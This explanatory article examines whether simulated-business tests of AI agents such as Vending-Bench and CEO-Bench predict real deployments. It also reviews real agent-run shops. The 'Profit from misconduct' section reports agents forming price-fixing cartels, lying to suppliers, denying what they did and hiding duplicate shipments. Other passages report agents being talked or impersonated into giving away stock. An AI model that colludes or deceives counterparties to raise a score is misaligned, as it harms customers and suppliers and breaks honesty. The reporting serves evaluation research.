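# Can tests of long-running AI agents predict how they will perform in real deployments?

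## What must a test of an AI agent show before it can guide a deployment decision?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. A chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, but an agent with access to the shop's systems can also look up the order, issue the refund and write to the customer. To do this, the model needs additional software, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls an agent harness or scaffold. Anthropic's engineering guidance describes this software as processing inputs, orchestrating the model's tool calls and returning the results. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) also includes memory, retry logic and the flow of execution. A test of an agent therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and the same model may do better or worse in another scaffold.

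Many newer tests set agents long-horizon tasks, in which many dependent decisions must fit together over hours, days or longer. In some of these tests, the agent manages a simulated business, with software simulating the customers, suppliers and market. In Vending-Bench, for instance, the agent operates a vending-machine business. Stock that an agent orders in March limits what it can sell in April. One complete attempt is called a run. These tests are appealing largely because a run uses only computing time and no real customer can lose anything.

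Someone about to trust an agent with real money or customers cares about outcomes in deployment, such as profit, the share of its work that people accept, and the rate of harmful actions. Anthropic makes a related distinction in its guidance, between what an agent says it did in a test and the outcome. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Even a correct reservation in a simulated database doesn't show that the agent would get a real passenger a seat. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, concluded that evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* on the OECD's AI policy site.

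### Research signals and decision-relevant evidence

People use test results as research signals, to show that a capability or a failure exists or that models are improving. They also use them as decision-relevant evidence, which changes what a particular deployer should do. A result that is excellent as a research signal can be nearly useless for a deployment decision.

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days on a platform built by their employer. All five towns had the same roles and starting conditions, but four each used a single model throughout and the fifth used a mix of those models. The outcomes ranged from stable self-government to the collapse of the entire population. This result is useful for research because it supports the concern behind the project, that tests lasting minutes or hours miss behaviour that builds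 up over weeks. But with only one town per model, nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to chance, and a retailer choosing a customer-service agent learns little about how often that agent will fail.

*From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), written after a roundtable of academics and practitioners from technology companies, makes much the same distinction for experiments on digital products. It treats learning and launching as separate goals. Netflix, for example, runs some experiments on changes it will not launch, whatever the result, to test a model of how its users behave. The paper argues that evidence should be validated for its intended use. A method for screening ideas only has to separate promising ideas from hopeless ones, while a method that supports a launch has to estimate the size of the benefits and harms. The paper also suggests that an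 organisation ask what evidence from live users would change its decision. The group broadly agreed that evidence should be validated for its intended use, but disagreed about whether simulated evidence can ever replace live experiments.

Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describe a "decision-maker's dilemma" in which a manager has to reinterpret abstract scores for a workplace that the testers never saw. A manager who is given an 11% "hallucination rate" still has to ask 11% of what, for whom and under which conditions. Schwartz and Waters are arguing for their own testing forum, but their criticism is valid whether or not one accepts that proposal.

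### Four decisions

How much a test must show depends on the decision. Choosing between two models is the easiest case. A firm that has already decided to use an agent only needs to know which model does its work better in its scaffold, and if it chooses wrongly, it loses the difference in performance between them.

Starting a limited pilot requires more. The firm needs some reason to think the agent is worth trying, and a cap on what it can lose. It can provide much of that cap itself by setting a small budget and having a person approve every payment. The pilot then produces more evidence. Chou and colleagues describe a sequence that starts with simulated and offline tests for screening, moves to pilots and live experiments, and ends with long comparisons against users who never received the change. Not every decision needs all of these stages. Chou and colleagues also recommend that a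 firm that screens by simulation try a random sample of the ideas the simulation rejected, since otherwise it never finds out what it wrongly rejected.

Unsupervised authority is harder still to justify, because nobody approves the agent's payments any more. The firm needs to know how often the agent will fail seriously, at real stakes, over the whole period it holds that authority. Comparing it with another agent does not provide that number. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) lists thresholds for scaling up and go/no-go decisions on pilots and decommissioning among the choices that evaluation should inform. Its example is a rail operator considering an AI tool that ranks job applicants. Managers want to know whether the tool saves staff time or creates rework, and whether employees will come to over-rely on it. A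 score for the underlying model does not show either. The example is an illustration, not a field trial, and because Schwartz is an author of both papers, they count as one line of argument.

Whether to release a model is the hardest of the four decisions. The developer is deciding on behalf of deployers it doesn't know, who will put the model into scaffolds that don't exist yet, and some users will intend harm. Averages matter less here because, as Chou and colleagues note, rare but damaging failures can block a launch even when average quality improves.

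### Validity and calibration

In psychology and education, validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a test score. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI and stresses that validity depends on the claim as well as the test. Solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is fair evidence that a system can solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the stronger the evidence has to be. Likewise, an agent's profit in a simulated shop is much better evidence that it can keep track of stock for a simulated year than that it can run a particular real shop.

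Construct validity is how well a test measures what its makers intend. A test of business judgement has poor construct validity if agents can get high scores by exploiting a bug in the simulated supplier's prices. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence for their benchmark's construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The sample stops at 2024 and covers language-model tests of every kind, so the figures don't describe today's agent tests specifically. They are still a reason for asking for evidence of construct validity before trusting a score.

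External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the setting of the test. A test with polite simulated customers has good external validity if the agent does equally well with angry real ones. Chou and colleagues give an example where external validity fails. A two-week experiment on a coding agent covers routine debugging, but after launch the users turn to moving whole codebases from one system to another. Analysts could reweight the results if only the mix of tasks had changed, but they cannot recover results for tasks that were never in the experiment, however much data they collected. The problem is worst in tests for dangerous properties. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged that none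 had high external validity. They suspect that responsible researchers may never achieve it for the most dangerous properties. The ratings are majority votes among three of the paper's authors and cover studies of models released up to mid-2025, so they are better evidence about the quality of the tests than about current models.

Predictive validity is how well test results forecast deployment outcomes measured later. If the agents that score higher in January have earned higher profits by December, the scores had predictive validity for profit. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) puts predictive validity at the forefront for AI evaluation and safety, which seems right for a deployer. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that a test can have predictive validity even when nobody agrees on what it measures. A retailer can use scores that forecast profit without defining business judgement, but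 then nobody knows why the forecast works or whether it will work for the next model.

Calibration is how closely forecast rates match the rates that occur. If a forecaster gives each of 100 deployments a 10% chance of serious failure within the year, and about ten of them fail seriously, the forecasts are well calibrated.

### Why a correct ranking can leave the failure rate unknown

A test can have predictive validity, in the sense that it ranks agents correctly, and still be useless for calibration, which means estimating how often they will fail in real use. Suppose three agents fail seriously in 1%, 2% and 4% of simulated years. In real use, the rates might be 3%, 6% and 12%, or they might be 15%, 30% and 60%. The test ranks the agents correctly in both cases, but a firm that can tolerate a 10% failure rate could use two of them in the first case and none in the second.

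Ndzomga found that the ranking of agents on a benchmark was easier to predict than their scores. Across eight benchmarks, he used a selection of each benchmark's tasks to predict how agents would do on the full benchmark. The predicted ranking stayed close to the true one in every condition he tried, with a rank correlation of 0.90 to 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. The predicted scores accounted for 90% of the variation in actual scores in the easiest condition, but 65% when the agents came from a scaffold the method had not seen, and 54% under random splits of the agents. These results are about predicting a whole test from part of the same test, which is a much smaller step than predicting performance in a business from a simulation.

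The ranking of models can also change with the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly the same models rank on the same tasks under different scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard to 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, though the second estimate is so uncertain that the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.58. Ndzomga found a rank correlation above 0.90 on Online Mind2Web, but he was comparing how complete agents rank on part of the test with how they rank on the whole test. This does not conflict with the low figure, which compares the rankings of models under different scaffolds. The comparison between scaffolds is the relevant one for a firm that plans to put a model into its own scaffold.

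Scores on small tests also vary by chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 of 15 tasks in one scaffold, 13 when that run was repeated with nothing changed, and 8 in another scaffold. Rankings can also change from one set of tasks to another. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a competition with public and hidden tests.

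### One decision worked through

Suppose an agent that pays suppliers' invoices would save a firm $20,000 a year, and that a serious failure, such as a large payment to a fraudster, would cost $200,000. Let *p* be the probability of a serious failure in a year. Assume that there is at most one a year and that the firm keeps the saving either way. The expected gain is then

$20,000 − $200,000 × *p*

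which is zero when *p* is 10%. Below that the agent pays for itself on average. At 4% the firm expects to gain $12,000 a year, and at 15% it expects to lose $10,000. A firm that a $200,000 loss would bankrupt should set its limit well under 10%, and so should one whose failures would fall on other people.

Some test results move the firm across the line and others, though they look impressive, leave it where it was.

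| Test result | What the firm learns | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| The agent earns twice as much as a rival in a simulated business | Perhaps which agent to prefer | None: *p* is still unknown |
| A well-calibrated method forecasts a 4% yearly failure rate | *p* is below break-even | Deploy |
| A further test lowers that forecast to 2% | *p* is further below break-even | None |
| The same method forecasts 15% | *p* is above break-even | Do not deploy |
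| A trial shows that staff must check so much that the saving is only $6,000 | Break-even falls to 3% | Reverses the "deploy" at 4% |
| A spending limit proves able to hold the loss to $50,000 | Break-even rises to 40% | Reverses the "do not deploy" at 15% |

The results in the last two rows are easy to miss. Each changes the decision without adding information about how often the agent fails.

A demonstrated failure is harder to use in a deployment decision. Say testers send the agent fake invoices and it pays one in 50. For research, this is clear enough evidence that the agent can fall for the fraud, but the firm's yearly risk also depends on how many fake invoices arrive. If the true rate is 2% for each invoice and the cases are independent, five fake invoices a year give a 9.6% chance of at least one payment, and six give 11.4%. The break-even point lies between these two risks, so one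 more invoice a year can change the decision, and the test doesn't measure how many the firm will receive.

The same arithmetic shows how much a test is worth. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 60% chance that the agent's yearly failure rate is 5% and a 40% chance that it is 20%. The average is 11%, so without further evidence the firm should decline. A perfect test would let the firm go ahead if the rate is 5%, gaining $10,000, and decline if it is 20%. That is worth 0.6 × $10,000, or $6,000, for a year's decision, and an imperfect test is worth less. If the firm had been sure from the start that the rate was between 1% and 3%, even a perfect test would have been worth nothing, because no result would have changed its choice.

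A developer deciding whether to release an agent has no single break-even point, because savings and losses differ between deployers. If 10,000 firms like this one adopted the agent, each with a 4% chance of a serious failure per year, the expected savings would exceed the expected losses for each firm, but together they should expect about 400 serious failures a year. Those failures might not be independent, because all the firms would be running the same model, and a fraudster who found one invoice that fooled it could send that invoice to all of them.

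## How do simulated businesses test an agent, and what do the scores measure?

Tests that put an agent in charge of a simulated business usually give it some starting money and score it mainly on how much it has at the end. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a test based on vending machines, lists others that simulate an online store, a cross-border shop, a supermarket, and up to four online stores that share a warehouse. Vending-Bench and CEO-Bench are useful to follow in detail. Vending-Bench simulates a simple business, and its maker, the company Andon Labs, has tested more than sixty models on the current version. CEO-Bench simulates a much more complicated business, and its results include several of the same models.

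### A year in Vending-Bench 2

The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. The location fee is $2 a day, or $730 over the year, so an agent that sold nothing would run out of money after 250 days. If it then failed to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row, the run would end early. According to Andon Labs' web page *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent is told to maximise its profits and bank balance over the year, and is also told that only the balance counts.

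The agent searches the internet for wholesalers and e-mails them to buy stock. Software simulates the wholesalers, and new e-mail arrives overnight. Once the agent has agreed on a price and paid, the goods go to a storage facility. The agent then has to move them into the machine and set prices. Card payments reach its account within a day, but it has to collect cash from the machine.

Software also simulates the customers. In the original version, described in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a language model sets each product's reference price, normal daily sales, and price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose a soda normally sells ten cans a day at $2 and its elasticity is −1.5. An agent that charges 10% more will sell about 15% less, or 8.5 cans. The software then adjusts sales for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety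 of products in the machine, and adds random noise. The agent doesn't see any of these numbers, so it has to work out patterns, such as busier weekends, from its sales.

Vending-Bench 2 makes the business harder to run. Andon Labs added problems it had met while operating real vending machines. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or promise one thing and deliver another, and even the honest ones bargain. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. However, the agent has better tools for taking notes and setting reminders. A full simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and a model writes 60 to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) on average.

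The scoring also changed. The original test stopped after 2,000 messages, however many simulated days had passed, and scored the agent's net worth, which was its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Vending-Bench 2 runs for a simulated year and counts only the bank balance. Counting only cash can change which run looks best. In the original test, only one of the ten runs by the two leading models ended with more cash than the $500 it started with, and it wasn't the run with the highest net worth. In the run with the highest net worth, the agent kept ordering new products instead of using what it had in storage.

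### The human baseline and the early failures

For comparison, Backlund and Petersson had one person with no prior knowledge of the original task do it for five hours through a chat interface. That person finished with a net worth of $844.05. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, averaged $2,217.93 over five runs, but its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with.

The human baseline is weak. It comes from one person's single attempt, so it doesn't show how much people's results vary, and the run covered only 67 simulated days, while OpenAI's o3-mini reached 222. It does show that a beginner can make a modest profit without a collapse. For Vending-Bench 2, the research organisation Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, though this is not a measured human result. The best model so far has earned about a quarter of that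 amount.

All the models in the 2025 paper had runs that went badly wrong, often because of a small misunderstanding. For example, when a supplier's e-mail gave an expected delivery date, the agent tried to stock the machine that morning and failed because the goods came later in the day. The agents often did something else instead of waiting and trying again, and they rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, and when the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it e-mailed the FBI to report a financial crime. o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages typing its tool calls as ordinary text, which has no effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and later demanded $30,926.50 from the supplier with one second's notice.

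Backlund and Petersson doubt that running out of memory explains the agents' failures, although each agent could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its memory filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. Nine averages are too few to rule much out, but GPT-4o mini also did worse when the researchers gave it a larger memory.

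### Which ranks can the leaderboard separate?

These were the top ten models on the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard in late September 2026. Each score is an average over five runs, and the last column shows the difference between neighbouring scores.

| Model | Average final balance | ± | Lead over the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 | $4,333 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 | $245 |
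| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 | $1,317 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,338 | $572 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | $1,604 | $733 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | $1,084 | $150 |
| GLM-5.3 | $8,164 | $787 | $146 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | $1,367 | $494 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | $1,346 | $181 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | $373 | |

A ± figure can denote a standard deviation, which describes how much single runs differ from each other, or a standard error, which describes how uncertain the average is. The shaded bands in Backlund and Petersson's charts are one standard deviation of five runs. If the leaderboard follows the same convention, the standard error of each average is the ± figure divided by the square root of five. That makes it about $936 for Claude Opus 5 and $528 for Claude Opus 4.7, and the standard error of the difference between them is

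√(936² + 528²) ≈ $1,075

The lead is $245, less than a quarter of that. With five runs each, a lead has to be at least roughly 2.3 times its standard error to be unlikely to arise by chance. From second to tenth place, no lead between neighboring models is that large. The largest, between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol, is about 1.7 times its standard error. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 is about 4.1 times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain first place on this reading of the ± figures. The same is true of the gaps between models far apart in the table, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. But if the ± figures are already standard errors, GPT-6 Astra's lead falls to about 1.8 times its standard error, and even first place is in some doubt.

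Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds six runs for each of three newer models. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. Andon Labs notes that this is the first time a Grok model has beaten the newest Claude Opus. The $1,302 gap between Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 is only about 1.2 times its standard error if their runs vary as much as those of Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 did. In four further games where the models competed directly, Claude Opus 5.5 finished $164 ahead of Grok 4.7.

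More runs would reduce some of this uncertainty, but only about how a model does in this particular simulation. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs, which here means twenty. With GPT-6 Astra, those would cost about $16,200. Though high for a leaderboard entry, that cost is small for a company about to give an agent control of a real business.

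### CEO-Bench

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts the agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and runs the company for 500 simulated days. The agent's score is the company's cash at the end. If the cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops. The agent has 34 tools for jobs such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers, and it can write its own programs to analyse the company's databases.

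The agent cannot see what customers want. The simulation has 26 groups of customers, and each customer has a maximum price they will pay and a minimum quality they will accept at each price. Customers subscribe if the product is good enough for its price, and may cancel if it no longer is. The agent sees only what a manager might see, such as subscriptions, cancellations, support tickets and complaints on a simulated social network.

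The results of a decision also arrive late. If the agent cuts spending on customer support, it saves money at once, but some customers become dissatisfied and leave weeks later. The company's reputation suffers among related groups, so fewer new customers arrive. Meanwhile, a competitor may have improved its product or the economy may have weakened. When the agent sees its revenue fall, it has to work out which of these caused it.

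Explicit equations determine almost everything that happens in CEO-Bench. Chen and colleagues chose this design partly because of a weakness they see in Vending-Bench, where a language model plays the suppliers and can reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would believe. Using equations avoids this problem, but it also makes CEO-Bench a weaker test of how an agent deals with people who lie to it or bargain hard.

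The researchers ran 16 models three times each. Four went bankrupt every time. Nine more completed the 500 days at least once but never finished with as much as their starting $1 million. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 made money, with $12.63 million, $11.31 million and $2.40 million in their best runs.

Those figures overstate the models' performance, because each is the best of three runs and a company gets only one attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in its other two runs, both around day 190. If a bankruptcy counts as zero, its average is about $3.8 million. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each went bankrupt once. All the runs also used the same random seed, which fixes the simulation's chance events, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would do in a different market.

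A simple program with no language model beat all the agents, finishing with $15.76 million. It keeps prices, usage limits and product tiers fixed, concentrates its advertising and development on a few groups of customers, and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Chen and colleagues tried many settings of this program in the simulation and reported the best one, whereas each agent had to learn the market during its run. A real company can't replay its first 500 days to find the right prices either. Still, the result shows that a simple policy can score high in CEO-Bench and that the models failed to find one. Like the agents, the program finished far below $2.2 billion, the researchers' loose estimate of the most that anyone could earn.

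The researchers also changed the simulation to see what makes it hard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found it much easier without a competitor, so the final amounts depend heavily on how strong the designers make the competition. When the researchers shortened the run to 50 days, every model finished with less money than it started with. The length of the run is therefore not the only difficulty, although 50 days may be too short for spending on growth to pay off. The scaffold also mattered a great deal. Claude Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Codex, than in the researchers' minimal scaffold. Claude Code and Codex are coding tools made by the models' developers, and a company might well use them.

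### Do the two tests rank models in the same order?

Six models allow at least a partial comparison.

| Model | Vending-Bench 2, average | CEO-Bench, best of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Not in the top ten | $12.63 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $11.31 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not in the top ten | $2.40 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $70,620 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | $54,327 |
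| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | $33,260 |

The four models with a figure in both columns rank in nearly the same order on the two benchmarks. Only GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7 swap places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. Adding Claude Opus 4.8, which ranks second of the five on CEO-Bench and last on Vending-Bench 2, lowers the correlation to 0.2. Claude Fable 5, which ranks first on CEO-Bench, would lower it further. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, averaged only $5,422 on Vending-Bench 2.

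With so few models, neither correlation means much, and the two tests differ in their scaffolds and in how they summarise the runs. But the reversal between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 is large. A retailer would choose Claude Opus 4.7 based on Vending-Bench 2 but Claude Opus 4.8 based on CEO-Bench. Both tests simulate a business and use money as the score. If they rank two models in opposite orders, at least one test will be a poor guide to which model would do better at any particular real company.

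### Why did Claude Opus 4.8 earn less?

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Claude Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, left the vending machine mostly empty for long periods, and rewrote the same strategy document around 100 times per run.

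Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 attributes the lower score to a change in training. Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, but found that this training also contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Claude Opus 4.8. The newer model behaved better in Vending-Bench, but scammers fooled it more easily and it negotiated less well.

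Andon Labs suggested a different cause on the same day. When an agent's history grows too long, the scaffold compacts it into a summary, which loses details. At the highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Claude Opus 4.7 and had its history compacted more than twice as often. Opus 4.8 earned more at a lower setting, which supports this explanation, but it still earned less than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's explanation may also be partly right. Neither company has published a run that changes only the training.

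Either explanation could account for the good result on CEO-Bench. The benchmark simulates the business with equations, so the agent doesn't encounter scams. Chen and colleagues' scaffold also clears every model's history at the start of each simulated week, leaving only a memory file that the agent maintains, so a model that compacts its history too often would be at less of a disadvantage to other models.

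### What does a bank balance combine?

Backlund and Petersson designed Vending-Bench to measure coherence over long periods. They made the tasks easy so that a failure would show that the agent had lost track of what it was doing. The failures of 2025 fit that interpretation well. Andon Labs finds that today's best models use tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year, show no decline in performance, and get good prices by bargaining persistently or looking for better suppliers. Differences in dollar scores at the top of the leaderboard therefore probably depend more on buying well than on coherence, so what the score mostly measures has changed as models have improved.

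Training for business tasks also makes the score harder to interpret. The removed training made Claude Opus 4.7 better at something Vending-Bench 2 rewards. That could be a real skill, which a company with dishonest suppliers would want, but it could also be partly a habit that works against simulated suppliers and not against real ones. We would expect a higher balance in both cases, so the balance alone can't show how much of the improvement would carry over to a real business.

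*AutoVend* argues that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, and lists tests that also trace gains and losses to particular actions. CEO-Bench includes some measures of this kind. Each simulated week, the agent has to forecast its cash four weeks ahead. In the first weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much more accurate forecasts than three weaker models. For a company deciding what to let an agent do, a record of accurate forecasts could be more useful than the final balance, because it helps show whether the agent understands the business or got lucky.

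### Profit from misconduct

A balance also includes money that an agent makes by cheating. Vending-Bench 2 would give the same score to an agent that earns $9,000 honestly and to one that earns $7,000 honestly and keeps $2,000 it owed customers in refunds.

Some of the clearest cases come from Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents run machines at the same location and compete for customers. They can e-mail and trade with each other but are scored separately. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing agreement that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. Claude Opus 4.8 colluded less often than earlier models, but after one agreement it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. Claude Opus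 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

Price-fixing needs competitors, so it cannot affect the scores of agents that run alone, but lying to suppliers can. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it invented the number. By that standard, Claude Opus 5.5 lied when it told a new supplier it was paying $1.00 for sodas that cost it $1.35. The supplier matched the false price, which saved the agent 35 cents a can. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers. In addition, GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

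It is unknown how much misconduct adds to the scores. An agent clearly doesn't need it to score well, because GPT-6 Astra has the highest average and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. Misconduct doesn't guarantee a high score either. Claude Fable 5 isn't in the top ten, although Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it moved back towards the deceptive behaviour of earlier Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less than Claude Opus 4.7, but it also lost far more money to scams, so the gap between their balances can't be attributed to honesty alone. A tester could isolate the effect of misconduct by running the same model with and without an enforced ban on lying and collusion, then comparing the balances.

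The leaderboard doesn't count some consequences that a real company would face. Price-fixing is a crime in the United States, and a supplier that discovers a lie may stop selling to the company. The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 also make the bank balance an agent's only measure of success, and many models show signs of noticing that the customers and suppliers aren't real. An employer could give different instructions that forbid lying and price-fixing. These runs can't show how often the models would misbehave under those instructions in a real shop.

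## How have agents fared when given real businesses?

Most agents that have run real businesses have lost money. The main exception is a group of vending machines in Anthropic's offices, which made a profit in most weeks by the end of 2025, after many changes and with a lot of human help. Andon Labs, the maker of Vending-Bench, set up nearly all of these businesses, so most of the results, both simulated and real, come from the same small company.

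### Vending machines in offices

Project Vend tried the idea behind Vending-Bench in a real office. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop at Anthropic in San Francisco, made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could search the web, and it kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once. People from Andon Labs restocked the shop for an hourly fee. The business was still partly simulated, because they also played the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose e-mail tool couldn't send real e-mails.

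The shop lost money. The agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual products, and it refused orders for sensitive items. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Customers also talked it into giving them discount codes. One pointed out that almost every customer worked for Anthropic and so qualified for the 25% staff discount. The agent agreed and announced it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

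A second report that December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a more successful phase, in which the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent now had software for tracking customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and could collect payment before ordering. Its prompts made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Another agent designed and sold custom merchandise, and a third acted as chief executive. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. People still approved purchases, filled the shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals with customers.

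The chief executive probably didn't cause the improvement. After the chief executive arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved the shopkeeping agent's requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the business may have become profitable in spite of the chief executive.

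Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Six language models ran the machines, which served more than 500 customers and made over $14,000 in sales. No agent made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly intervened. Agents in the report trade under the same name as Anthropic's Project Vend shop, so the two sets of results probably overlap and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

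Human interventions made the financial results look better than the agents' decisions warranted. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. During the same promotion, it agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. By its own estimate, it had promised goods that would cost about $493,000 in return for $40. It cancelled orders only after someone questioned the promotion and it asked Andon Labs for advice. In another case, people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody received one, because a person has to make the final purchase.

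Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the setups from both phases in their newsroom. The agent had to order stock, set prices and make a profit, but the reporters quickly manipulated it, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). It gave away its entire stock and went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The bankruptcy shows that a profit in one office is a poor guide to results in another, even when the business is nearly the same. It doesn't alone show that the improved setup failed, since the reporters tried both.

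### The San Francisco store

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. Its manager is an agent called Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the store opened. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent $100,000 and a credit card, according to the news site Observer. Luna found contractors, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. In May, Luna estimated that the store cost about $14,300 a month to run and took in $6,000 to $8,000, a monthly loss of $6,300 to $8,300.

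Early reports disagree about the store's finances. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg article, puts the store's first losses at about $13,000, while Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* gives that figure as the amount Luna had spent. *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* (Pena, 2026) quotes Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund as saying in April that Luna was making a profit, which is hard to reconcile with the reported loss. Luna calculated that the store needed about $500 a day to break even, but sales of $6,000 to $8,000 a month come to only $200 to $270 a day.

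Luna also forecast that it could make a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders thought that unlikely. In September, five months after the opening, Slashdot's summary of a visit by the news site SFGate described the store as having no customers and still losing money fast. t3n's *KI-Agentin als Chefin* (2026) also reported losses that month, but found the staff content.

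The agent, Luna, doesn't run the store alone. Andon Labs employs the two workers, guarantees their pay and handles personnel matters, such as what they are owed when Luna cancels a shift. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, written in Luna's voice, claims that Luna makes most daily decisions without human input but consults a board when its tools break or it is unsure about strategy. This is the agent's own description and not a record of who made each decision.

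Some of Luna's mistakes were basic. It failed to schedule anyone to work on opening day (SFist, 2026). *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that it first needed a reminder of a policy it had written itself.

### The Stockholm café

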